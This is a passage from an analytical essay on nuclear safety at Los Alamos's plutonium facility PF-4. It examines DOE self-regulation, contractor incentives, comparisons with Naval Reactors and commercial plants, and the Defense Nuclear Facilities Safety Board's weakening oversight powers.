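|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety attitude | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Technical excellence | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Operational excellence | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Safety resources | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Performance assurance | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 32 | 31 |

DOE did best on its written requirements, its scientific base and the authority it gave to people on site. For example, workers could stop unsafe work, and local staff could take charge in an emergency. It did worst on providing resources for safety and checking its own performance. The board found that the department did not give safety and productivity equal weight when it set budgets and schedules, and that its independent oversight was too weak.

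One of the board's examples came from the Savannah River Site, where DOE tried in 2001 to reuse waste tanks from the 1950s to avoid slowing another operation. The first tank leaked immediately. DOE and its contractor did not pump the waste below all the known leaks, because they wanted to limit the effect on production.

The board graded the department, mainly its central organization, so the grades can't show how Los Alamos compared with Livermore or a science laboratory. The board did not explain how much evidence it took to change an attribute's grade. Several attributes also overlap, including three on safety research or testing, so a single weakness could lower several grades. Matthews and colleagues said the patterns mattered more than the individual grades.

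The study also wasn't neutral, since it supported the board's recommendation of May 2004, which the board's evaluation of DOE had helped to shape. The board finished its list of attributes after the public hearings, so DOE's witnesses could not address all of them.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger limitation. The board measured DOE against an ideal, and a respected private company might also have fallen short on many of the 68 attributes. The grades suggest that DOE lacked much of what reliability theory calls for, but not that it was worse than organizations with competitors. Still, NNSA's own review of the *Columbia* disaster gives the grades some support, because it concluded that NNSA had technical and organizational problems similar to those the accident board had found at NASA.

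### Naval Reactors and commercial plants

Naval Reactors, a joint program of the Navy and DOE, shows that a public organization can do better. Matthews and colleagues called its safety record excellent. About 80 percent of its headquarters staff were scientists and engineers. Its director served for eight years, while most senior leaders at DOE headquarters stayed for about two. Naval Reactors' headquarters set the technical requirements and audited compliance, and program managers were not free to trade safety for output.

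The Navy's submarine safety program is a more concrete example of learning from failure. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after seawater leaked into the engine room. The system for blowing water out of its ballast tanks was too weak to save it, and the reactor shut down, so the ship lost its main propulsion. Investigators found that the builders had treated the specifications for the reactor systems as mandatory but those for the rest of the ship as goals.

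The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which imposed strict requirements on any component whose failure could cause flooding or prevent a submarine from recovering. Technical authorities outside the chain of command control these requirements, and the people who carry out the work can't waive them on their own. In 1968 the Navy lost another nuclear submarine, the *Scorpion*, which had not received all the SUBSAFE upgrades. Matthews and colleagues reported that the Navy had since operated more than 100 nuclear submarines without losing another. They thought DOE's sites had a history of repeating one another's mistakes.

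The praise for Naval Reactors calls for some caution. Matthews and colleagues gave no near-miss counts for it, so readers cannot compare its record with the weekly reports from PF-4. They also presented it as a model high-reliability organization in the same study that set out the ideal for DOE, so it was unlikely to score badly against that ideal.

Commercial nuclear plants show that private owners can also run reactors with few injuries, but their low injury rates should not be too reassuring. In February 2002, inspectors looking for cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the head of its reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.

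Before the discovery, Davis-Besse was ranked the top performer in its region. Many engineers believed the acid would not corrode the vessel head because the head was hot and dry, although such corrosion had already occurred at French reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that licenses commercial plants, knew about leaking acid and corrosion but did not connect them. Its inspectors also failed to ask why rust particles were clogging the plant's air coolers. An NRC task force concluded that the plant's operator and the regulator could have prevented the damage. According to Matthews and colleagues, the operator had apparently put production ahead of safety.

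Davis-Besse is therefore an example of the danger people fear from commercial operators, and it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on an independent regulator. It doesn't cancel out the good record of the other plants. One plant also can't show how much competition contributed, because an operator may put production first even if its customers have no other supplier.

Naval Reactors and the weapons laboratories both have public money, a federal owner and no commercial rivals, and both come at least partly under DOE. These shared features, including freedom from competition, therefore can't explain their different records or Naval Reactors' better reputation. The difference could come from Naval Reactors' technical staff, the long tenure of its directors and its strict central standards, which DOE could in principle adopt.

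The difference could also come from the work itself. Operators of a reactor fleet repeat a limited set of tasks on equipment they know well, whether the Navy or a company owns it. Los Alamos does hundreds of different operations with fissile material and often changes them for research. This fits Schulman's view that high reliability depends on long experience with a well-understood system, so Naval Reactors' methods might achieve less in a laboratory than on a submarine.

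But the variety of its research only partly excuses Los Alamos. Making pits is repetitive manufacturing, and keeping labels accurate and telling the operations center about ventilation changes are routine tasks. Livermore, which also handles plutonium, kept a wider margin in its criticality calculations. Comparing PF-4 with a commercial plant making the same parts would be the fairest test of competition's effect, but the United States has no such plant.

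## Pressures that remain when there are no market rivals

There is good evidence that four pressures pushed the weapons laboratories toward risk even without commercial rivals. Safety and output shared a budget, the government set demanding production goals, operators faced little penalty for accidents, and skilled staff often thought they needed fewer rules. The contract change at Los Alamos, which introduced bidding and larger fees, also provides a rough before-and-after test.

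### One budget for safety and output

DOE policy makes protecting workers, the public and the environment a priority in all its work, but Matthews and colleagues found that safety and output in the weapons program competed for the same money. DOE rewarded contractors for reaching milestones but addressed safety mainly by punishing failures. Managers sometimes had to choose between safety and a deadline, and the hope of a reward often influenced them more than the fear of punishment.

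Experience can make an unsafe shortcut look safe. Suppose skipping a check has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an accident. A manager who skips it 20 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and even after 100 times the chance is still about 60 percent. Most managers who take the shortcut will therefore have a record that seems to justify it. Matthews and colleagues worried that such successes would make people complacent and gradually reduce the margin of safety.

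They also reported that project schedules left too little time for all the necessary training and testing, and that DOE often tried to start or restart operations before they were ready.

Upgrades to the ventilation at PF-4 have had to compete for money in this way. In 2016 DOE began paying for them out of operating funds instead of treating them as a construction project with its own budget line. A staff review that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) sent to the energy secretary found that funding problems had since paused or delayed several purchases, including earthquake-resistant fans, a diesel generator and a replacement for an obsolete backup power supply. Much of the equipment for that replacement was already at Los Alamos. The review doesn't establish that pit production took the money, but upgrades that depend on operating funds are easy to postpone.

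Like a company, the laboratory pays for safety and production from one budget. Unlike a company, it won't lose customers to a cheaper rival if it spends more on safety, but it also can't raise its prices to cover the extra spending. It has to persuade NNSA and Congress to provide the money, and they also want it to produce pits.

### Reason's cycle without bankruptcy

The psychologist James Reason described in 1997 how an organization can alternate between favoring production and favoring protection. While things go well, it lets protection decline in order to produce more. An accident or near miss then alarms its managers, who add protection and accept lower output. After a quiet period, they let protection decline again. Spending too much on protection can bankrupt a business, while spending too little can lead to a catastrophe. In Reason's hypothetical example, the organization repeats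 the cycle several times before a catastrophe destroys it.

Matthews and colleagues saw this cycle in the history of the nuclear weapons program. The 1969 fire at Rocky Flats led to many new rules on handling nuclear materials. More accidents and deaths in the mid-1980s brought closer oversight, and a forest fire that threatened Los Alamos in 2000 led to better emergency planning. They admitted they could not measure whether these reactions were making the swings smaller or merely hiding the approach of a serious accident. The cycle also fits too easily, because any organization that has accidents and responds to them will appear to follow it.

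The cycle needs some changes to describe a national laboratory, which cannot go bankrupt by being too careful. Such a laboratory could in principle stay well protected indefinitely, but its owner can at any time push it back toward output by cutting its budget, setting a deadline or replacing its operator.

Carelessness is also less of a threat to a national laboratory's survival than to a company's. A large enough accident can destroy a company, but Los Alamos survived the waste drum failure of 2014 because the government paid for the damage and still needed the laboratory. In a market, accidents may eventually put some careless companies out of business while more careful ones survive. The government can't rely on that process when only one laboratory can do the work, so it has to make the laboratory learn in some other way.

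### Pit production and the PF-4 safety basis

Congress has required DOE to make more pits, and DOE is expanding PF-4 so it can produce at least 30 a year. Defense Daily reported that Triad began phasing in round-the-clock work there in April 2025 because its managers had decided that pit production now needed it. Longer hours create more opportunities for mistakes, so incidents could become more frequent even if workers on every shift are as careful as before.

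PF-4 is also the only DOE facility that can process large quantities of plutonium in many forms. Jay Coghlan, the director of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, told Searchlight New Mexico that this was partly why the Safety Board paid it so much attention. If one of several competing suppliers closed for repairs, its customers could buy elsewhere. If PF-4 closed, much of its work would have to wait, so in this respect having no rivals makes it harder to stop work for safety.

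The main dispute over PF-4's safety basis concerns what would keep plutonium inside the building if an earthquake started a fire. In an active confinement system, fans keep the air pressure lower inside the building than outside, so air leaks inward and leaves only through filters. A passive system relies on the structure and filters alone. Under its own rules, DOE prefers an active system. After a Safety Board recommendation in 2009, DOE promised to make part of PF-4's ventilation strong enough to provide active confinement after a severe earthquake, but NNSA abandoned that plan in March 2022.

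NNSA's administrator said that an active ventilation system that met the required standard would need far more work than the agency had planned. NNSA would instead replace individual parts as needed, which would make the ventilation more reliable but not bring it up to the standard. DOE had argued in 2010 that strengthening the whole system was unnecessary and would be prohibitively expensive. It had also strengthened the building's outer structure and upgraded the sprinklers to survive an earthquake.

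Without the fans, DOE has to calculate how much plutonium would escape. This depends on the leak path factor, the fraction of the airborne material that gets out of the building. In its draft safety basis of April 2024, Triad estimated this at 1.6 to 6.7 percent for PF-4's first floor after an earthquake of a size expected once in 2,500 years. If no controls worked, a fire after such an earthquake could expose a member of the public to 257 rem of radiation. Triad calculated that the sprinklers and other controls would reduce the dose to about 7 rem. DOE's guideline is 25 rem, so the true dose could be about three and a half times Triad's figure before it exceeded the guideline.

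The dispute is over whether that margin covers the errors in the calculation. Each result depends on one assumed state of the building after the earthquake, including which doors are open and which walls are standing. The model also assumes that the sprinklers put a fire out, whereas safety analysts normally assume that sprinklers of this type only stop it from growing. Triad checked its airflow software against measurements of wind around a simple cube and found errors of up to about 10 percent in some places, and PF-4 is much more complicated. Triad then fed the results of one model into the next without calculating how the errors might build up.

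The laboratory's analysts replied that other assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, such as the assumption that the plutonium was already in the air when the fire began. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff judged the controls adequate overall, but found parts of the analysis too optimistic or poorly justified. The board's acting chair, Thomas Summers, was more critical. In his letter of October 10, 2025, he told the energy secretary that some assumptions could not be verified, which made it more important to finish the delayed upgrades.

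PF-4's sprinklers share a water supply with ordinary buildings. An earthquake could break the pipes to those buildings and leave PF-4 short of water, so for now workers would have to go outside and close valves by hand. DOE expected to finish separating the supplies in 2026, but the staff warned of delays.

DOE could have made the same choice about ventilation without a deadline for producing pits, since the work is expensive and severe earthquakes are rare. The dispute is therefore better evidence of budget pressure than of schedule pressure. Either way, DOE decided that the safer design cost too much, even though it has no commercial rivals.

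DOE has also explicitly accepted some risks to get work done. It plans to bring large amounts of heat-source plutonium from Idaho to PF-4 for repackaging. The analysis found that some earthquakes could cause very high radiation doses off the site, and that existing controls could not reduce them enough. DOE headquarters approved the work anyway, on the condition that staff watch more closely for combustible material in the building.

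NNSA approved the new safety basis in February 2026. It puts most gloveboxes in a lower earthquake category, with less demanding checks, because the underlying requirements had changed since the old safety basis. Gloveboxes that protect the public in the most serious accidents kept their existing requirements. Triad decided to adopt the glovebox change early. It was replacing many gloveboxes to support pit production and other work, and it told NNSA's field office that the change would make the replacement work much more efficient, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026).

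ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026) presents the change as a sign of pressure to streamline work as demands on the laboratory grow. Triad's explanation makes that plausible. But Triad had only brought forward a standard that NNSA had already approved, and greater efficiency does not always reduce safety. Whether the change reduced safety depends on how much protection the old category gave workers and whether they needed it.

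The same weekly report described a small failure in which two containers of fissile material arrived at one glovebox at the same time and exceeded its posted limit. The conveyor's indicator lights and the communication system were not working, so staff were using runners to carry messages, and nobody had coordinated the two deliveries. The total was still within the amount analysts had evaluated, and the laboratory gave the infraction its lowest severity rating. But a facility with a growing workload needs working conveyor lights, and repairing them takes money and time that managers could otherwise spend on production.

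### What an accident costs the operator

Because the government reimburses its costs, the operator of a laboratory can't increase its profit simply by spending less on safety, as an ordinary company might. But it escapes most of the cost of an accident. After the waste drum burst in 2014, the operator of Los Alamos lost 90 percent of its performance fee for the year, about $57 million. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* (2017), the government had by then spent an estimated $1.5 billion on the consequences, so the operator's loss was less than 4 percent of that. It was still a substantial loss for the companies that owned the operator, about as much as the operator typically earned in a year.

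Fines added little to this. The Center examined 21 major fines that DOE said it could have imposed on weapons contractors over ten years and found that the department had waived or reduced 19 of them, taking $3.3 million off a possible $7.3 million. The U.S. Code's *Civil monetary penalties for violation of Department of Energy safety and whistleblower regulations* allows the energy secretary to reduce or cancel such penalties, and there can be good reasons to do so. DOE waived a $412,500 fine for the 2011 Sandia explosion because it believed that Sandia had since improved its safety culture, although the Center pointed out that Sandia had had two more serious accidents in the meantime.

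The small size of the fines matters more than the waivers. The contractors earned more than $2 billion in profit over the same ten years. DOE would have taken less than 0.4 percent of that profit even if it had collected all $7.3 million in fines.

The University of California had been even better protected, because the law exempted it from paying penalties for nuclear safety violations. DOE assessed nearly $2.5 million in such penalties at Los Alamos between late 2002 and early 2007, and GAO reported that the university paid none of it because of the exemption. The Department of Energy (2007) acknowledged the exemption when it cited the university for violations that would otherwise have cost it $1.1 million. The regulation, as published by FindLaw, also exempted the university for its work at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, and the University of Chicago for its work at Argonne.

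Congress changed the law in 2005, but according to a note in the U.S. Code, the change does not apply to violations under contracts signed before August 8 of that year. The new operator of Los Alamos signed later and so could be fined. The old exemption covered nuclear safety, and the university paid no fines for exposing workers to plutonium. Because the exemption did not cover security, DOE could seek $3 million from the university over the classified documents found in 2006, the largest penalty it had ever assessed.

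Fees give NNSA more leverage than fines, but it has not always used them to reward lasting improvement. In June 2008 GAO reviewed the fee at Los Alamos for its effect on security, not safety. Of the $51.3 million available for fiscal 2008, only $1.43 million depended on specific security targets, and only $30,000 of that was for planning future improvements. In fiscal 2007, the operator earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million tied to such targets despite the 2006 security breach. NNSA penalized the operator for the breach through another part of the fee, paying only 35 percent of the more than $10 million that depended on its judgment of the laboratory's leadership.

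Larger fees may not have made much difference. The Center for Public Integrity cited a 2013 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which found that fees at DOE's laboratories were not a major motivator because every laboratory received most of the money. In an internal 2010 paper, Sandia also denied that its staff worked harder when the fee was at stake. Sandia had a reason to take this view, because it was hoping to exchange performance fees for a larger fixed profit.

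The threat of losing the contract may matter more. Gregory Friedman, DOE's inspector general for 17 years, told the Center that nothing got a contractor's attention better. But DOE seldom carries out the threat, and GAO has estimated that DOE's contracts last 17 years on average, including extensions. In 2012 the operator of Los Alamos scored too low to earn another year on its contract, but NNSA gave it the year anyway. NNSA's deputy head called this a "one-time pass" to support the laboratory's new director. PF-4 stopped work the next summer, and the waste drum burst the following winter.

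### Experts and rules

In the early Cold War, safety in the weapons program depended mainly on the experience of technical experts, who worked with few regulations and little oversight. Output and risks were both high. By 2004 DOE had far more rules, but Matthews and colleagues still saw a tendency toward complacency, and even arrogance, because of past successes.

A scientist whose student was injured by a laser in 2004 had reportedly followed poor safety practices for a number of years, according to GAO. Each year without an accident could have made him more confident, although his methods had not become any safer.

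Senior managers sometimes shared the view that outside rules did little good. In 2011 the directors of DOE's laboratories asked to be freed from the department's safety oversight, arguing that nobody had shown that its enforcement made workers safer. They may have been right, given how rarely DOE collected a full fine, but this could equally be a reason to strengthen enforcement.

Experts are also right to object to some rules. In the late 1980s DOE responded to safety concerns with frequent, disorganized inspections and changing requirements that contractors struggled to follow. The Safety Board itself urged DOE to replace this approach with one that made safety part of planning each job. Research on high-reliability organizations supports giving experts room to act when something unexpected happens, but it gives much less support to letting them waive routine precautions on their own judgment.

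For PF-4's safety basis, Triad's analysts had calculated that the building's protection would still work if a room held three times the expected amount of combustible material. They thought such a buildup too unlikely to require a formal limit. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff wanted one, partly because they had often seen trash and other items left where the rules did not allow them. The analysts' calculation assumed that people would keep the rooms reasonably tidy.

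Competition does not seem to prevent this kind of confidence. Many engineers at Davis-Besse, a commercial plant, also trusted a mistaken belief about corrosion. But a research laboratory without rivals may be more prone to such confidence if its managers value scientific reputation above careful routine work.

### Before and after the contract changed

If rivalry makes hazardous organizations careless, Los Alamos should have been safer before its operator had to compete for the contract. DOE decided in 2003 to invite bids, opened the bidding in 2005 and chose a winner that December. The 2004 stand-down therefore came when the University of California still held the contract but knew it would have to compete for the next one.

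| Period | Operator | Contract competition | Fines for nuclear safety | Examples of serious lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | University of California | None | Exempt | Unauthorized nuclear facility in use for five years |
| 2003 to May 2006 | University of California | Bidding expected, then under way | Exempt | Laser injury and stand-down |
| June 2006 to October 2018 | Los Alamos National Security | Won by bidding | Liable | Misplaced plutonium rods, closure of PF-4, waste drum |
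| Since November 2018 | Triad | Won by bidding | Liable | Repeated failures of waste bags and of notification |

Serious lapses occurred in every period. DOE cited the university in December 2002 for the unauthorized facility, so that violation must have begun when there was no prospect of a rival bid. Many of the laboratory's safety documents were also out of date by then. The new operator inherited this problem and promised to bring all but one of the laboratory's nuclear facilities into compliance by the end of fiscal 2007, but by November 2007 only 2 of the 19 complied.

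The available counts are not enough to tell whether safety improved or worsened. GAO counted 23 accidents serious enough to investigate from October 2002 to June 2007, a period that includes time under each operator, but it did not analyze trends in them. When the laboratory cited a recent fall in security incidents as a sign of progress, GAO replied that the period was too short to tell.

Even with better counts, it would be hard to separate the effect of competition from everything else that changed in 2006. The operator became liable for fines, and the maximum performance fee rose from $8.7 million in fiscal 2004 to nearly six times that in fiscal 2008. The amount of hazardous work and the thoroughness of reporting may have changed too. The university also remained a partner. DOE replaced the operator after an especially bad few years, so some improvement would have been likely even if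 replacing it had no effect.

Violations began before anyone expected competition for the contract, so competition cannot have caused those early violations, and its absence did not prevent them.

### Whether contracting caused the later failures

Someone who believes that insulation from the market makes laboratories safer could argue that Los Alamos failed after 2006 because the government had introduced profit and contract competition there. On this view, the worst failures are evidence against those pressures, and nobody has yet tested insulation fairly.

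There is some evidence that financial pressure can weaken safety even without market rivals. In 2004, before the new contract existed, Matthews and colleagues warned that DOE's plans to pay contractors for delivering on time and within budget could unintentionally weaken safety. The new operator then missed its deadlines for repairing the criticality safety program, and a specialist who left accused a company official of dismissing the need for such a program. The warning deserves more weight than a later explanation would because it came before these events. The directors of the weapons laboratories also served as presidents of the companies that ran them, so they had to think about profit as well as the government's work.

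But the criticality safety program was already failing to meet DOE's requirements in 2005. The investigators of the plutonium rods incident found no deadline pressure, and a profit motive does little to explain why a worker ignored a sign. Also, if fees hardly motivate laboratory staff, as the Sandia paper claimed, they are unlikely to have caused the failures. They could still have influenced the executives, who decided how many criticality analysts to hire.

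The 2006 contract probably made some existing weaknesses worse, or at least failed to correct them. That would count against running a plutonium laboratory for profit, but it would not support the claim that public ownership keeps such pressures out. DOE chose to invite bids and NNSA decided what the fee would reward, and no competitor forced either decision.

Los Alamos has always faced some pressure, from its budget and from a government that wanted weapons. If a fair test of insulation requires the absence of both, no public laboratory is likely to provide one. Los Alamos came closest in the long period before 2003, when the university had no rival bidders and paid no fines for nuclear safety violations. DOE was already finding serious violations during that period.

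## When the owner is also the customer and the regulator

DOE found many of the violations at Los Alamos, including the unauthorized nuclear facility for which it cited the University of California in 2002. But unlike most inspectors, DOE also wrote the rules that the university broke, owned the site, and needed the work that the laboratory was doing there.

### What self-regulation means

DOE writes the nuclear safety rules for its own sites, judges whether the sites follow those rules, and buys what the sites produce. Hiring contractors to run the sites doesn't separate these jobs. DOE oversees the contractors but also needs their plutonium pits and experiments, so a strict ruling against a contractor also delays DOE's own program.

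Commercial nuclear power once had a similar arrangement. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress broke it up in 1974. The new NRC took over licensing commercial plants, while the weapons sites went to an agency that soon became part of DOE. A company now needs an NRC license to run a reactor, and NRC can fine the company or shut the reactor down. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close because operators had been sleeping in the control room. NRC doesn't own the plants or sell their electricity, so it loses no output of its own when it closes one.

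NRC may choose not to use this power. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the corroded reactor vessel, by the end of the year. NRC then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February, and the cavity was found only after the plant shut down.

NRC has also become less independent. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that in June 2025 President Trump fired an NRC commissioner who had spoken about the importance of independence, and that more than 400 people have left the agency since he took office. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes a proposal to cut NRC's annual inspection hours by 40 percent while keeping the inspectors stationed at each plant. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy while arguing that regulators must license reactors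 faster to meet the demand for power. The contrast with DOE is therefore smaller than it was, but NRC still has legal powers over commercial plants that nobody outside DOE has over nuclear safety at PF-4.

DOE can also exempt its own projects from its rules. In Nevada, NNSA is building an underground laboratory for plutonium experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA's leaders considered exempting the site from requirements on automatic fire suppression and the safety of people underground, although the agency's own expert analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. In a January 2026 report to Congress, the Safety Board (DNFSB 2026) objected that NNSA had conditionally approved the exemption while the board was still waiting for access to review the plan. An exemption isn't always careless, since a rule written for ordinary buildings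 may suit a tunnel badly. But NNSA wanted the experiments, went against its own experts' conclusion, and didn't need anyone else's consent.

DOE can also change the rules. After Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy in May 2025, DOE began removing requirements meant to reduce workers' exposure to radiation, according to High Country News' *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs* (2026). The department said it was still evaluating what changes its standards needed. NRC was considering looser limits too, so a separate regulator does not guarantee protection from political pressure. But unlike NRC, DOE has projects of its own that stand to gain when it relaxes a rule.

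### One safety concern on its way up

In May 2026, workers training to inspect containers at PF-4 noticed a glovebox that exceeded its criticality limits. The posted rules allowed 6.6 liters in total and 2.2 liters in any one container. The containers' combined volume was 6.62 liters, and one container's volume was 2.84 liters, 29 percent over its limit. The glovebox had been over its limits for about two months. Earlier inspections had overlooked a container of cleaning solution and the volume of an outer container that held small vials. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that the infraction received the lowest severity rating and that managers met to discuss remedies, such as making the signs easier to read.

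The contractor's own workers caught this mistake, which is how DOE's system is meant to work. If they had missed it, or if their managers had ignored them, several other people could still have taken up the problem.

| Who might raise or receive the concern | Whom they work for | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Worker or supervisor | Contractor | Stop the job |
| Facility managers and laboratory director | Contractor | Stop a job, a building or the whole laboratory |
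| Field office | NNSA | Order the contractor to stop; approve or reject the safety basis |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | DOE headquarters | Assess and report; investigate for possible penalties |
| NNSA administrator and energy secretary | Federal government | Stop work at any site they control |
| Safety Board and its resident inspectors | Independent federal agency | Investigate, require reports and give advice |

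Contractor self-assessment is the most detailed check because the contractor has the most people and knows the work best, but it is also the most exposed to the contractor's interest in finishing on time. Enterprise Assessments does not run any of the programs it examines, but it reports to the head of the same department. The Safety Board is the only body in the table outside DOE and its contractors, and the only one that cannot stop work or seek a penalty.

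That makes the field office especially important, because its staff are on the site every day, don't work for the contractor, and can order the contractor to stop. In May 2026, the office at Los Alamos had only about 75 percent of its planned staff, and NNSA managers expected it to lose several more people within months, many of them in safety oversight. The staffing plan also predated the faster pace of work at the laboratory. If the need for staff had grown by a fifth since then, the office would have had less than two-thirds of the people it needed.

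Federal oversight can shrink while hazardous work continues. When funding lapsed at the start of fiscal 2026, NNSA sent most of its federal workforce home, but its contractors continued nuclear operations. In an April letter to the energy secretary, DNFSB (2026) wrote that six of NNSA's seven field offices eventually kept some facility representatives, the federal employees who watch nuclear operations in person, on duty. Their duties did not necessarily match the amount of work under way, and some contractors did significant work with little daily oversight. The Safety Board and NRC both keep their resident inspectors at work during such lapses, so DOE could have done the same.

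The shortage extends beyond the weapons laboratories. Cary reports in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* that the federal staff at Hanford, a contaminated former plutonium site in Washington State, fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025. Across DOE's cleanup program, GAO found 59 vacancies in positions key to safety. DOE kept the work going partly by moving some federal tasks to the site contractors. Officials said the vacancies had not yet stopped any work, but this offers limited reassurance because part of an overseer's job is to stop work when necessary.

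### What the Safety Board can make DOE do

Congress created the Safety Board in 1988 because many members of Congress doubted that DOE could oversee itself. Weapons production had taken priority over safety during the Cold War because it was urgent, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had weakened public trust in nuclear work generally. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) suggests that Congress may have been acknowledging that an internal overseer might trade off safety against DOE's other goals.

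The board has only about 110 staff to watch roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities at ten sites, with resident inspectors at five of those sites. By law it should have five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one political party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

The board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation. The board must publish it for public comment, and the energy secretary must answer in writing. The secretary can reject all or part of it. If the secretary accepts, DOE must write an implementation plan, and if the work takes more than a year, it must tell Congress why. For a severe or imminent threat, the recommendation also goes to the president, who makes the final decision. The board cannot order DOE to do anything, so it depends on publicity and its members' reputation.

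DOE accepted Recommendation 2004-1, on oversight, in July 2004, and its results were mixed. The board wanted DOE to strengthen its central technical expertise before giving field offices and contractors more responsibility. In response, DOE appointed central technical authorities, senior officials responsible for keeping nuclear safety requirements consistent, and gave them expert staff. By 2013 federal overseers had still not fixed the criticality safety program at Los Alamos, but a warning from federal experts led to the closure of PF-4 that year. The recommendation had called for that kind of expertise, though it is hard to know whether DOE would have had it anyway.

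DOE can reject the board's later recommendations or delay acting on them. It rejected one from 2019 on the safety of tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site. The board then asked for annual progress reports, and DOE missed the one due in April 2026. In Recommendation 2020-1, the board said that DOE's nuclear safety rules were too vague to ensure adequate protection. DOE promised a new order to clarify them by December 2024, and experts from industry, DOE and the board helped to draft it. In May 2025 DOE said it could not give a completion date, and by July 2026 it had not delivered the order.

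DOE does take some outside advice. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that DOE had carried out 73 percent of GAO's recommendations, compared with 77 percent across the government. Those recommendations cover everything DOE does, so the figure can't show how DOE treats advice that would slow weapons work.

### The attempt to bring in outside regulators

In the 1990s DOE came close to giving up self-regulation. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary appointed an advisory committee, which recommended in December 1995 that outside bodies should regulate nearly all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear facilities. A year later DOE announced that it would ask Congress to transfer regulation of nuclear safety to NRC in stages, over about ten years.

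The next secretary, Federico Peña, tested the idea first. Between 1997 and 1999, NRC and DOE ran trials at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a radiochemistry center at Oak Ridge and a storage basin for used fuel at Savannah River. NRC staff examined each site as if for a license, but they had no power to enforce anything. They concluded that NRC could regulate such places without many changes. DOE concluded from the same trials that the benefits did not justify the cost and the unresolved legal questions, and it dropped the plan in 1999 under Peña's successor, Bill Richardson.

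Both agencies had an interest in their own conclusions, since NRC stood to gain authority and DOE to lose it. The trials also avoided the hardest cases, since none of the three sites made weapon parts. NRC's experience there is therefore a poor guide to what it would have cost to license PF-4, an older building with large quantities of plutonium and changing work. The Safety Board told Congress in 1998 that it saw no good reason to put defense nuclear facilities under another regulator. It had a stake too, but it knew those facilities better than NRC did.

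In 1997 NRC took over safety regulation from DOE at two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio. DOE still owned the plants but had leased them to a corporation the government was preparing to sell. But the proposal to transfer safety regulation of the laboratories needed the support of DOE, which would lose its authority, and it lapsed when that support ended.

### Losing access and losing members

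In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which restricted the Safety Board's dealings with DOE contractors. According to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*, DOE's deputy secretary told a public hearing that the department would preserve the board's access, but the members were not convinced. Congress then strengthened the law on access, and in 2022 DOE and the board signed an agreement on how to work together.

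Meanwhile, the board was struggling to keep the three members it needs for a quorum. It last had all five members in 2017. It fell below three from October 2023 to July 2024, and again when its chair, Joyce Connery, left in January 2025. Its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his term on October 18, 2025 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025), leaving Patricia Lee, a specialist in radiation protection, as the only member. Summers's letter about the delayed safety upgrades at PF-4 was one of the board's last acts before he left, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025).

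GAO warned in September that after a year without a quorum, the board would essentially be able to offer only non-binding advice. The board reached the one-year mark at the end of January 2026. Its staff can still inspect facilities, and before leaving, Summers delegated the authority to require reports from DOE to senior officials. But the board can no longer hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, which DOE would have had to answer publicly.

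Board officials also told GAO that DOE might take a board with vacant seats less seriously. DOE officials replied that the vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the board. The following April, DNFSB (2026) wrote to the energy secretary that some DOE career officials were citing the board's lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer its requests.

The same letter objected to a DOE memorandum of March 10, 2026, which claimed that the secretary could decide for himself whether a request fell within the board's jurisdiction. The law gives the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The board interprets this to mean that the secretary can deny access to an individual who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for the job, but can't overrule the board on what it needs to see.

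Lee took the complaint to Congress in a report on July 10. DNFSB (2026) called the access problems the most significant in the board's history and listed eight requests that DOE had explicitly refused in the first half of the year. They included requests for access to a regular call on which NNSA discusses safety lessons with its sites, and for schedules of plutonium experiments in Nevada. NNSA had also approved permanent exemptions from the safety basis rules for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. It refused to show the board the technical reviews behind the exemptions, saying the reviews were for internal use.

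Most of the eight refusals concerned Nevada, and none was specific to Los Alamos. But the report also listed requests that DOE had not answered, several of which bear directly on PF-4. One was for a plan to improve pit production, whose terms of reference included reducing safety basis requirements and reevaluating criticality controls. Another was for a completed study of pit production by DOE's own assessors. DOE had also not delivered its annual criticality safety figures, due in January. Los Alamos has a long history of trouble with criticality safety, so a missing year of data makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the laboratory has improved.

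DOE's reasons have some merit. It told the board that some meetings dealt with decisions DOE had not yet made, or mostly concerned buildings outside the board's remit. People may speak less frankly about an unfinished plan when an outside critic is listening. But the board's staff had attended one series of these meetings for a decade, and safety problems are usually easier to fix before a decision is made.

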